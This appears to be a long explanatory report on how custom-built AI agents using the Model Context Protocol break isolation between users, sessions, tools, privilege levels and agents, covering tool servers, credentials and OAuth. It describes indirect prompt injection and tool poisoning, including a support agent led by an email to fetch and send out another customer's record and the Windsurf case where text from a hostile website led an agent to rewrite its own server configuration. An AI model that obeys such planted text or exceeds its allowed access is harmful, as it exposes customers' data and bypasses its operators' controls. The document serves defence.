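# Security risks of custom-built AI agents: how tool servers, tool catalogues, memory stores and multi-agent communication break isolation

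## How a custom-built agent is wired, and what isolation means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, step by step, towards a goal. Besides returning text to the user, as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, look up a database row or send a message in a company's name. Organisations build custom agents by connecting a model to the systems they already run, and often to a store of notes from earlier work and to other agents.

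Those systems used to keep one customer's file separate from another's, incoming mail from internal records, and an intern's rights from an administrator's. In security, this is called isolation, which means that data and instructions on one side of a boundary can reach or affect the other side only by a permitted route. Operating systems have had to provide it since several people first shared one computer, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now face much the same problem. How much isolation remains depends largely on how the builder connects the agent's parts.

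### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The host, which is the application that runs the model, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the host runs it, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

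The text that the model reads at one step is its context window (engineers also use the phrase for the maximum length of that text). In Codex, every new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. An email that the agent read at its second step is therefore still in the window at its twentieth, unless the text has grown too long and the host has replaced it with a shorter substitute. The model only outputs requests, and ordinary program code carries them out, so a builder can add a check before a request is carried out.

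Pirch and colleagues write the same loop as an algorithm. When an event e arrives (a message, say, or a scheduled trigger), the host builds the system prompt

p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e)

from the agent's identity I, the memories M_e that bear on the event, the tool set T, the descriptions S of installed skills and the session context C_e. The event itself becomes the user prompt, and every later model output and tool result joins the same list of messages. So the function f takes in material of quite different origin and returns one text. In a case study of four open-source agents, OpenClaw and three relatives, Pirch and colleagues found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. Those are assistants that run in an environment the user controls, and a company's agent need not copy their faults. The bare loop contains nothing to prevent them, though.

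### Tool servers, the catalogue, memory and other agents

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a classification of threats to the protocol, describes MCP as the de facto standard.

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across a network. A client is a connector inside the host, and each client talks to exactly one server. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host, which also controls any traffic from one server to another. (A revision of July 2026 removed sessions from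 the protocol itself, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), and kept this division of roles.)

The principle separates the servers but not the results they return. Each result goes back to the host, which in the basic version of the loop puts them all into one context window. The model can then copy a line from the first server's result into the arguments of a call to the second, so data passes between the servers without either one accessing the other directly.

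The model chooses from the tool catalogue, a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. Codex lists its own tools, the model provider's tools and tools from MCP servers together, but its sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run, covers only its own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. The model picks a tool largely by its description, which Shen and colleagues point out is free text that the protocol does not validate. An attacker who controls the description can therefore place instructions there, which is known as tool poisoning.

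A memory store is a database or set of files in which the agent keeps information for later sessions. When a new task arrives, the host searches the store and copies relevant entries into the context window. Messages from other agents also enter the context window as text, whatever route they take. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that present themselves as MCP servers, so that a programming agent can call a database agent as if it were a tool. Separate standards, such as the Agent-to-Agent protocol, handle coordination at a higher level. The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others.

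### A support agent

A software company might build an agent for its support desk. The agent is one model running in one loop, with four tools that let it read customer email, query customer records, open tickets in the code repository where the company's engineers track faults, and send replies. An incoming email starts the loop. The agent's standing instructions are to identify the customer, answer the question if the records allow it, open a ticket if the email reports a fault, and write back.

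The host gives each email a fresh context window and discards it once the reply has gone out. The system has no memory store and no second agent. The records tool can look up any customer, because the company cannot know who will write next. All engineers can read the tickets, but only support staff may read customer records. No employee approves individual calls before the host runs them.

### Five boundaries

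An agent of this kind can break isolation at five boundaries: between users or tenants (customer organisations that share a service), between sessions, between tools, between privilege levels and between agents. At each boundary, information can reach a place it should not, which breaks confidentiality, or data or instructions from the wrong side can change a result or an action, which breaks integrity.

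| Boundary | Failure of confidentiality | Failure of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Users or tenants | A reply to one customer contains another customer's address | One customer's message changes the answer that another customer receives |
| Sessions | Details from Monday's case turn up in an unrelated case on Thursday | An instruction or a wrong assumption from an old session steers a new one |
| Tools | A private field from the records tool ends up in a ticket | Text that the email tool returned decides which record the agent looks up |
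| Levels of privilege | An engineer with no right to customer records reads them through the agent | Someone without the right to change a record gets the agent to change it |
| Agents | One agent forwards data that the recipient has no business holding | One agent obeys a message from another as if it came from the company |

One event can belong in several rows. If a customer obtains a stranger's contract, the boundary between users has failed, and so has the boundary between privilege levels, because the customer never had the right to query records.

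The words "except by a permitted route" matter because the support agent is built to move text from an email into a ticket, so a flow between tools is not in itself a failure of isolation. The company wants the customer's error message in the ticket but not the customer's home address. Both would travel through the same tool in the same kind of call, and the ticket server cannot determine which one the company meant to permit.

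*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundaries differently. It surveys the field by the agent's interfaces with its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. It classifies each attack by the interface where isolation first breaks, which is a sensible way to handle attacks that involve several interfaces and helps trace how a compromise spreads. None of these five boundaries separates one user from another, though that is probably the most important boundary for a company whose agent serves thousands of customers.

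*Taming Various Privilege Escalation* states the user boundary formally. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that keeps, for every user u, a separate state

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

made up of the user's context, tool calls, tool responses, a record of information flows, and memory. The aim is non-interference: the states of any two users are independent, so nothing that one user does can show in what the other gets. This is a demanding standard, and a useful one, because it excludes integrity failures along with leaks. It reaches only as far as the state it covers. Two customers with fully separate contexts can still affect each other through a database to which the agent writes on behalf of both.

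### Instructions and data in one text

Conventional software can hold such boundaries partly because it can keep instructions apart from data. Processors and operating systems enforce a rule called W⊕X, which allows a region of memory to be writable or executable but never both, so that bytes from an outsider do not run as a program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats the rule as foundational but acknowledges that advanced attacks bypass it. Databases can separate instructions from data more cleanly. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks for the values, and the database engine never interprets what a visitor types into a blank as a command.

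A language model has no such division. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far. The company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's email form a single sequence. Developers can label parts of that sequence, as Codex does by giving every item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have. They can also train models to prefer the company's instructions over anything in an email that looks like an instruction. David C sees all such measures as trying to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, and he thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed the database version. That forecast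 could turn out wrong, but for now a label only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text, whereas a parameterised query makes this impossible in a database, so an attacker whose first email fails can try again with another.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the system. For example, someone could email the support agent a plausible question along with a request concerning another customer's record. The email tool returns the text, and the host appends it to the window. At the next step, the model may treat the request as part of its job and request that record. The host receives a well-formed call to a tool that the agent is allowed to use, with nothing to show that the email prompted it, and runs the call. The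 record enters the window, and the reply tool can send it outside the company.

The records server worked normally here, answering an authorized request from a program. The failure is an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, recounts the original case, from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one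 it was using for which file.

His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file could not supply one for it. David C accepts that builders can repair a classical confused deputy, but calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy whose risk they can only reduce. This seems right about the model, but the deputy in the support agent is the whole program, including the host. The host could in principle send the records server a token for the customer who wrote the email. The model would still be just as easy to confuse, but it would have less data to disclose.

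### Failures that need no attacker

Many isolation failures, unlike indirect prompt injection, do not require an attacker. Gaire and colleagues divide the risks of MCP into security failures, which an adversary causes, and safety failures, in which the system does harm without one. They add that the two overlap. For example, a planted document can lead a model to wrongly treat a deletion as authorised, and a model that invents a tool's parameters can send private data to a public log.

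Some isolation bugs do harm only if someone exploits them. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a web security company, describes servers that hide a tool from certain users but still accept their calls, so anyone who can send a request directly can use the tool. A memory store can leak without any such attempt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, from April 2026, covers MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced disclosure between users to a pooled store whose search returned one user's entries to another.

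Isolation between users can fail even when nobody attacks and every component works as its builder intended. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that several users share. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question, means the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no warning. When the researchers ran later users' tasks with and without the earlier exchange in the shared state, the exchange changed the outcome in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset. These results show that the problem can occur but give little indication of how often it would in an ordinary office, because the researchers wrote the misleading conventions by hand, paired them with related tasks, and tested only GPT-4o, a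 model from 2024.

Over-broad permissions are the other common cause, as Hardy's compiler also shows. He insists that its code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. He does not say whether the user who named the billing file meant harm or made a mistake, but the file was lost either way. Agents tend to start out with over-broad permissions too. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them, partly because there is no developer to write an access policy and the user provides only a request in plain language.

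That excuse is weaker for a custom-built agent, because the company is the developer and knows which tools it connected. But the company doesn't know in advance what each email will require, so it gave the support agent a records tool that can open every customer's file. Even without an attack, a model that confuses two customers with the same surname can then put the wrong contract into a reply.

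## Tool servers: separating processes and clients

A tool server can mix up two customers even when the model does not. How easily this happens depends on whether the server runs as a local process with one client or as a network service with many.

### Local servers

The simplest place to run a tool server is the machine that already runs the host. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *stdio* (2026) describes this arrangement. The client starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads the answers from its standard output. Operating systems give every program these two streams, and the method, STDIO, is named after them. Each message takes up one line, and all messages share one channel. When the client has finished, it closes the input stream, and if the server does not exit, the client forces it to stop.

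STDIO separates clients well because each host starts its own copy of the server, with its own memory and streams, and each copy serves only one client. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because it limits access to that client. If a local server listens for HTTP requests instead, other programs on the machine may be able to reach it, and so may a hostile web page in the user's browser, through an attack on address lookups called DNS rebinding. A local HTTP server therefore needs an access token or a restricted channel.

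The server is much less isolated from the machine it runs on. It runs with the client's privileges, so on an employee's laptop it can normally read whatever the employee can read, including the files and keys of other local servers. The principle that one server should not see into another governs what the host sends them, but it doesn't stop two programs under the same user account from opening the same folder.

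A local server is therefore about as dangerous as any other program the employee installs. However, the host takes the command that starts the server from a configuration file or a settings page, so anyone who can write there can change that command.

### The dispute over launch commands

In April 2026 the security company OX Security claimed that the official MCP code lets this configuration run any command. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the company attributes the fault to the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, and calls it an architectural decision rather than a coding error.

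GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users enter the launch command for their own tool server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating system command entered there ran on the machine that hosted the agent. The researchers who found this first suspected a LangChain adapter library, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code underneath, which passes the configured command to the operating system. The caller receives a connection if the command starts an MCP server and an error if it doesn't, but the command has run in either case.

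This does no harm as long as the developer writes the command into the program, which is the use that the SDK's designers had in mind. The trouble starts when someone else can supply it, and OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several products in which someone could:

- Letta, a hosted platform for agents with memory, offered only network connections on its settings page, but its servers also accepted the STDIO type. With an ordinary account, the researchers altered a connection test and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
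- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a STDIO server without logging in. The researchers found over 915 copies on the public internet.
- Flowise had foreseen the risk and permitted only certain programs. One of them accepts a further command as an argument, which was enough to get round the check.
- In Windsurf, a programming editor, the agent itself could write to the configuration file. Text from a hostile website led it to add an entry, and the editor ran the new command without showing the user the change.

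OX's totals are harder to assess. It reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the 7,000 as servers on public addresses with STDIO active and the 200,000 as an extrapolation from them, but it is an anonymous repost of a press report and so a weak source. If that description is right, neither figure measures how many machines a stranger could take over, because active STDIO is harmless until a stranger's input reaches the launch command. OX's statement that it ran commands on six live platforms is much firmer evidence. OX also claims ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but its table of ten products has only nine different CVE numbers, since Bisheng and Jaaz share one. It marks only three of the products as patched.

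Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also considered developers responsible for checking the input. Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters.

Anthropic has a point, since the function is meant to start programs, and people who can already edit the configuration on their own laptops gain no new power from it. The argument about permission fits programming editors, where a user can approve or refuse a change to a file. OX names Windsurf as the only editor in which the attack needed no user interaction, and even there the victim first copied a prompt from the attacker's site. But the argument does not fit Letta or LangFlow, where someone other than the machine's owner supplied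 the command, and nobody asked the owner for permission. The protocol's own guidance covers this situation, warning that although STDIO is not inherently vulnerable, a proxy service that starts servers on request can turn a web attack into control of the whole system.

OX found that several capable teams made the same dangerous mistake with the same function, which is a good reason to make the function harder to misuse, but doesn't show that every program built on the SDK is open to attack. One of its proposed remedies is a setting that developers must switch on before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. This seems easy to add and would at least have warned them. An allowlist of commands would also have to specify the exact arguments, or it would fail as Flowise's did. The company with the support agent can avoid the problem by writing its launch commands into the program and making sure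 that none of the agent's tools can edit them.

### One process, many clients

A remote server receives requests over HTTP. In the current transport, Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a separate request to a single address, and the server replies with either one object or a stream of events tied to that request (Model Context Protocol transport specification, 2026). The server's code doesn't run on the user's machine, so the server has no direct access to the user's files and receives only what the host sends it.

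Separation between clients is now weaker than with STDIO. The server may run as a single operating system process, which can hold the data of all its clients in the same memory. Whether an answer reaches the right client then depends on how the program tracks which client sent each request.

In the official TypeScript SDK, this could fail without warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry dated 4 February 2026 in a public vulnerability database, covers versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10. GitHub's advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* reproduces, describes two errors. In both, the developer creates an object once and reuses it for several clients.

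One error concerns the transport, the object that receives HTTP requests and returns the replies. It keeps a table linking each request's number to the connection waiting for the reply. The SDK's standard client numbers its requests from 0, so two clients soon use the same numbers. Suppose customer A's client sends request 4, a slow search, and the transport links number 4 to A's connection. Before the search ends, customer B's client sends its own request 4, and the transport overwrites the entry with B's connection. When A's search finishes, the transport looks up number 4 and sends A's results to B. B's client is waiting for a reply with that number, so it has no obvious reason to reject this one. Replies to every type of request can leak this way.

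The other error concerns the server object, which holds the tools and a reference to one current transport. Each time another client connected, the SDK silently replaced that reference. If A's request was already under way when B connected, the final answer still went to A, because the SDK had stored A's transport when it started the request. But the progress messages and user questions that a tool can send before it finishes were sent towards B. They reached B unnoticed only if the two clients' request numbers also matched; otherwise the SDK raised an error. If A sent a new request after B had connected, the SDK misrouted the final answer too, and A's client waited until it timed out.

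| How the developer set up the server | What could reach the wrong client |
|---|---|
| New server and transport objects for every request | Nothing |
| Sessions, each with its own server and transport objects | Nothing |
| Sessions with their own transports but one shared server object | Progress messages and questions to the user |
| No sessions, a new transport for every request, one shared server object | Progress messages and questions to the user |
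| No sessions, both objects shared | Answers of every type |

A developer who tests with one client will never see either error, since both need at least two clients at the same time. From version 1.26.0, the SDK stops with an error when a program tries to connect a server object that is already connected, or to use a transport without sessions for a second request. After upgrading, a server that used to leak may fail instead, and its developer still has to create separate objects for each request or session.

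A failure at Asana, which sells project management software, had a similar result. Asana opened its MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025, as Lyons reported in The Register, and on 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) records that Asana disabled the feature from 5 to 17 June and reset all connections. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that the company informed customers on 16 June. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files.

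Asana told customers only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" their information (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* goes further and describes a month of leaks, though it adds that each user's access scope limited what could leak. There was no outside attack. Lyons notes that Asana gave no details of the coding error, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shared object caused it.

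### What the July 2026 revision changes

Before the Model Context Protocol was revised on 28 July 2026, a client began work with a remote server with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session ID that the client repeated in a header of every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that a server using sessions had to keep track of which client it was serving, hold transports in memory and clear them away afterwards. The revision removed both the handshake and the session. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. Requests can also carry the name of the client program, but this name does not prove who is calling.

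Many tools still need to remember something from one call to the next. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed that the server issue a handle, a short identifier that the model reads in a tool's result and passes back as an argument. For example, a shopping server returns a basket number when the model creates a basket, and the model includes that number when it adds an item. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can reason about handles and pass them between tools.

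Servers used to ask the user questions by sending the client requests of their own over a connection that the client kept open. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) replaces these requests with a result that marks the tool call as incomplete and contains the question. For example, a tool that needs the user to confirm a deletion returns such a result. The client then collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached.

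The server may attach a block of its own state to the question, which the client returns unchanged with the answer. Because the block passes through the client, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the server protect it against tampering and include the authenticated principal (the user or program whose identity the server has verified), an expiry time and an identifier for the original request. These measures stop another user from submitting the block, but the same user can still submit it twice. If an action must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher, the server has to enforce that itself.

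Tool lists and some other results now carry caching instructions, which the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) sets out. One field states how long a copy stays fresh, and another, the scope, states who may share it. A cache may reuse a "private" result only within the same authorisation context, so a different access token needs a different cache. Any gateway may serve a "public" result to any user, even if the original request required a login. If a server labels a customer-specific tool list as public, a gateway can show one customer's list to another. The protocol's official Python SDK guards against this by marking every result as private and immediately stale unless the developer chooses otherwise. In *CacheScope*, a page of the PHP SDK's documentation, Hertel calls the scope a security boundary. The scope is a boundary for cached results but doesn't protect calls, so the server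 still has to check each one.

The revision eliminates some errors. It has no session numbers to steal, and servers no longer send requests of their own, so they cannot send a question to the wrong client that way. The maintainers also removed a function for listing long-running tasks, because without sessions it could not safely limit the list to the caller's own tasks.

The mix-up of request numbers in the TypeScript SDK is a separate problem. The advisory found that sharing objects was most common in deployments that already worked without sessions. A protocol can require every request to stand alone, but it can't control how long an object lives inside a server process, so developers still need to create fresh objects rather than share them. The older arrangement also didn't disappear in July. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support is still being rolled out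 across its products, and clients that support both versions fall back to the old handshake when they connect to an old server.

### Who has to check the handle

Critics mainly object that the revision leaves more of the security work to developers. In a VentureBeat essay, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that a handle is just a string in the conversation, so anyone who can read or insert text there can exploit it. An attacker could plant an instruction in a ticket and obtain a valid handle without contacting the server directly. Backslash Security, a vendor whose analysis Kale cites, adds that handles have no built-in tie to a user and that each developer will check them differently.

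The essay's title is true only of a server that accepts a handle as proof of identity, which the protocol's guidance forbids. The old session numbers also needed protection from theft, and the guidance for earlier versions has a section on it. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that not every implementation used sessions to establish identity or authorisation. A session number travelled in a header that the model never saw, but a handle is in the context window alongside emails and web pages, and the model can copy it into any other tool call. Kale is right that this creates a new route for theft, and that the remedy is now up to the developer, because the guidance only recommends tying a handle to a user.

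Suppose the company with the support agent moves its records server to the new revision. Once the agent has identified a customer, a tool opens a case and returns a handle, which later calls use to fetch contracts and invoices. In a careless version, the handles are consecutive numbers and the server checks only that the case exists. A customer emails about case 5212 but types 5213 by mistake. The model passes that number to the records tool, the server returns a stranger's contract, and the agent puts it in the reply. An attacker could do the same by trying one number after another.

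Long random handles would prevent guessing, but they would not help if the agent copied a handle into a ticket that every engineer can read. An engineer who can send calls to the records server could then open a customer file that only support staff are allowed to see.

In the correct version, the server ties each handle to the authenticated user. The customer signs in, and the host obtains a token that the records server can verify. When the server opens a case, it stores the case under both the customer's identity and the handle. On every later call, it takes the identity from the token, never from the model-written arguments, and looks up the case using that identity and the handle in the call. If the model passes on someone else's handle, whether from a typing error or a planted instruction, the server finds no matching case for this customer and refuses the call.

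The support agent as described cannot do this yet. Its cases begin with an email, and a sender's address does not prove who wrote it. If the agent also uses a single account of its own for every call to the records server, all the handles belong to that account, and the check passes for every customer's file. Binding handles helps only if the host sends credentials that identify the customer each call is for.

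Until then, the host could at least record the handles issued while the agent works on one email and block calls that contain any other handle. This would catch the mistyped number but wouldn't help if the agent had opened the wrong customer's case.

### What containers and sandboxes contain

A container is a sandbox that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system and the network. The protocol's guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox, with few privileges at first and explicit grants for anything more, such as access to a particular folder. OX gives similar advice. If an attacker runs the kind of command OX describes in a container without access to the user's home folder or the internet, the command still runs, but it can reach little beyond the container.

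How much a sandbox helps depends on what the builder put inside it and which processes it covers. On a hosted platform, if a container holds the password to a shared customer database, an attacker who runs a command in that container can get the password. The sandbox in Codex doesn't cover MCP servers. If the agent can write to the configuration that starts its servers, as in Windsurf, a planted instruction may be able to start a new server outside the sandbox.

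A container doesn't restrict what a server sends through its permitted connection. If the records server returns the wrong customer's contract, the host will place it in the context window no matter how well the company has isolated the process. The errors in the TypeScript SDK would also have occurred inside a container, because both clients' data were in the same process. A separate container for each customer organisation would have kept such a leak within one organisation, but it would have meant running many more containers. With a remote service, the provider makes that choice. However tightly Asana's customers restricted their own machines, they couldn't affect what happened on Asana's server.

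## Credentials: whose authority a tool call carries

A records server can refuse a customer's request for someone else's contract only if the tool call shows which customer it is made for. That depends on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove who it is or what it may do. A single tool call usually needs more than one credential.

### From the email to the database

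Suppose a customer asks the support desk about her contract. Her request goes to the host, the host calls the records server, and the server queries the customer database.

Since an email would not prove who she is, she signs in on a support page. She gives her password to the company's login service, and the host receives a token that represents her. The MCP client inside the host then presents a credential to the records server, usually a token or key that it sends in a header with every request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server may not require a credential. (Local servers that use STDIO take their credentials from the environment, which in practice means from settings that the host passes to the program at startup.) Finally, the records server presents a credential to the database.

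The database receives only this last credential, and uses it to decide which rows to return and which identity to log. If the records server always uses one account of its own, the customer's sign-in makes no difference to the database, and only the records server can keep her from reading other people's files. Servers often fail at this. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers commonly store an authorisation and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them.

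### Four designs

| Credential | What a hijacked support agent could reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Every customer's record, and anything else the account may open for other programs | The account, but not which program or person was behind the call |
| Static key | Whatever the key's owner may open, until someone revokes the key | The key's owner, who may have had nothing to do with the call |
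| The user's own delegated token | What that user may open, within the token's limits and until it expires | The user, and perhaps the client program |
| Separate identity for each agent | Every record this agent may open, which at a support desk is still all of them | The agent, but not the customer it was working for |

The first two designs often occur together, because a static key is one way to prove a service account's identity. Anyone who steals the key can use it from another machine, without the agent, for as long as it remains valid. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how such keys reach tool servers through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file that the host manages. Trail of Bits saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Hosted agents store credentials elsewhere.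 Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* gives the example of Microsoft Security Copilot, for which Microsoft keeps on its servers the passwords, keys or client secrets that customers provide for their other security products.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* compares a credential configured on the server with a token that the client obtains when needed. The server credential has no role-based control, so an intern's request can carry the same rights as an administrator's. The token is easier to trace and less exposed, provided the client stores it in a vault.

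A delegated token limits damage best when each user has little access, such as a customer who can open only her own file. It limits damage much less when the user is a support employee who may open everyone's. It also requires a signed-in user, and the support agent often has only an email. Giving the agent its own identity removes that requirement and lets the company revoke one agent without stopping the others, but the log no longer shows for whom the agent acted. According to Zhou and colleagues, South and colleagues have proposed extending OAuth with agent-specific credentials so that a company can audit the whole chain of delegation.

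Even without such a scheme, a company can compare its host's log with the records server's. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol documents how requests can carry a trace identifier for this purpose. The identifier helps an investigator match entries in the two logs, but it gives the records server no reason to refuse a call.

### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth is a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A separate authorisation server checks the person's identity and issues an access token to the program.

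In MCP, the client first calls the tool server without a token. The server rejects the call and directs the client to the authorisation server. The client generates a one-time secret and opens the authorisation server's login page in the user's browser, sending only a value derived from the secret. The user logs in and sees a consent page that shows the program's name and the access it requests. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with a short code. The client must present the original secret to exchange this code for a token, a protection called PKCE that makes an intercepted code useless on its own.

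The token has a list of scopes, such as permission to read files but not to change them. If a call needs more, the server lists the missing scopes and the client requests a new token. Under the protocol, clients should request the old scopes along with the new ones, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions mid-task. The agent's permissions can therefore grow during a long task, and an agent hijacked near the end can do more than one hijacked at the start. Clients may also receive a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens after the user has left.

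### How a proxy becomes a confused deputy

Many tool servers are proxies for another company's service. Such a server checks the token that the MCP client sends, but it also acts as an OAuth client of the outside service. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for example, has to obtain a Notion token for each user. Zhou and colleagues found this double role in 81 of the 119 servers they tested.

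The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how an attacker can gain a user's authority through a proxy. The proxy uses a single client ID at an outside service for every program that connects through it. When a user first approves that ID, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser and skips the consent page next time. An attacker can register a new program with the proxy and lure the user into starting a login for it. Because of the cookie, the outside service skips the consent page and reports approval to the proxy, which then sends its own authorization code to the attacker's redirect address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can act as the user in the outside service.

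Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy had real authority and used it for the wrong party. The user had approved the proxy but never the attacker's program. Under the guidance, the proxy must show its own consent page before it contacts the outside service. The page must name the program, the permissions and the redirect address, and the proxy must record each user's approval separately for each program.

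### Why a server must not pass a token on

MCP forbids a proxy from forwarding the token it received from the client. Forwarding can save the developer work, and it seems to preserve the user's identity because the service behind the proxy sees the user's token instead of a shared account.

Each token is meant for one recipient, known as its audience. If the records server accepts tokens issued for the company calendar, anyone who steals a calendar token can also read customer records. When a proxy forwards a client's token to another service, that service may treat the token as already checked by the proxy. The service's log may then show a source other than the proxy that sent the request. The proxy may also be unable to read the token, in which case it cannot tell its own clients apart. A client that obtains a token valid at the other service can also call that service directly, bypassing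 any limits the proxy imposes.

A server must therefore accept only tokens issued for it, and obtain a separate token for the service behind it. The second token can still represent the same user. The audience check also depends on the authorisation server. According to the Model Context Protocol, tokens are bound to their intended audience only if the authorisation server supports it.

### Which revision closed which flaw

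The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. The maintainers have since added most of what other OAuth deployments already used.

| Revision | Change | Flaw it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Servers with authorisation must use OAuth 2.1, and clients must use PKCE | Servers had no common way to authorise callers, and stolen codes could work |
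| June 2025 | Clients name the target server when they request a token, and servers check it | A token for one server could work at another |
| November 2025 | Published client descriptions become the preferred form of registration | Attackers could register programs with misleading details |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server sent a reply | A client could send a code to the wrong authorisation server |
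| July 2026 | Clients keep registration credentials separate for each authorisation server | A client could present one server's credentials to another |
| July 2026 | Dynamic client registration becomes deprecated | New software would otherwise go on adopting open registration |

The check on replies, called issuer validation, is meant to prevent mix-up attacks. Duende Software (2026) explains that these are possible when a client uses several authorisation servers and an attacker controls one of them. The client starts a login with the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to an honest server, where the user logs in as usual. The client's records still name the attacker's server, so the client sends the attacker the authorisation code that the honest server issued. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that in older OAuth deployments many applications typically shared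 one authorisation server, whereas an MCP host connects to many tool servers that may each have a different one.

Under the new rules, the authorisation server should include its address in the reply, and the client must compare it with the address it recorded before the login. If the two differ, the client must not send the code anywhere. If the server neither includes its address nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds as before, without this check. Including the address could later become mandatory under the proposal behind this change to the Model Context Protocol.

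Registration credentials identify the client program, not the user. A client must now store them under the address of the authorisation server that issued them, and register again if a tool server switches to a different authorisation server. Without this rule, the client might send the old credentials to a new authorisation server named by the tool server.

Dynamic client registration, which the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended, lets a program register itself. This is convenient when thousands of desktop programs need to connect to thousands of servers, but it also lets an attacker register. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 114 of 119 servers accepted any redirect address from an anonymous program. On 72 of them, the consent page didn't show the address, so a user couldn't notice a wrong one, and 81 let clients omit or weaken PKCE. These results show that a server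 can use OAuth and still send codes to an attacker. The shares apply to servers with dynamic registration, since the researchers selected for it, and the 119 remained from 1,118 candidates after they removed duplicates and servers they could not test.

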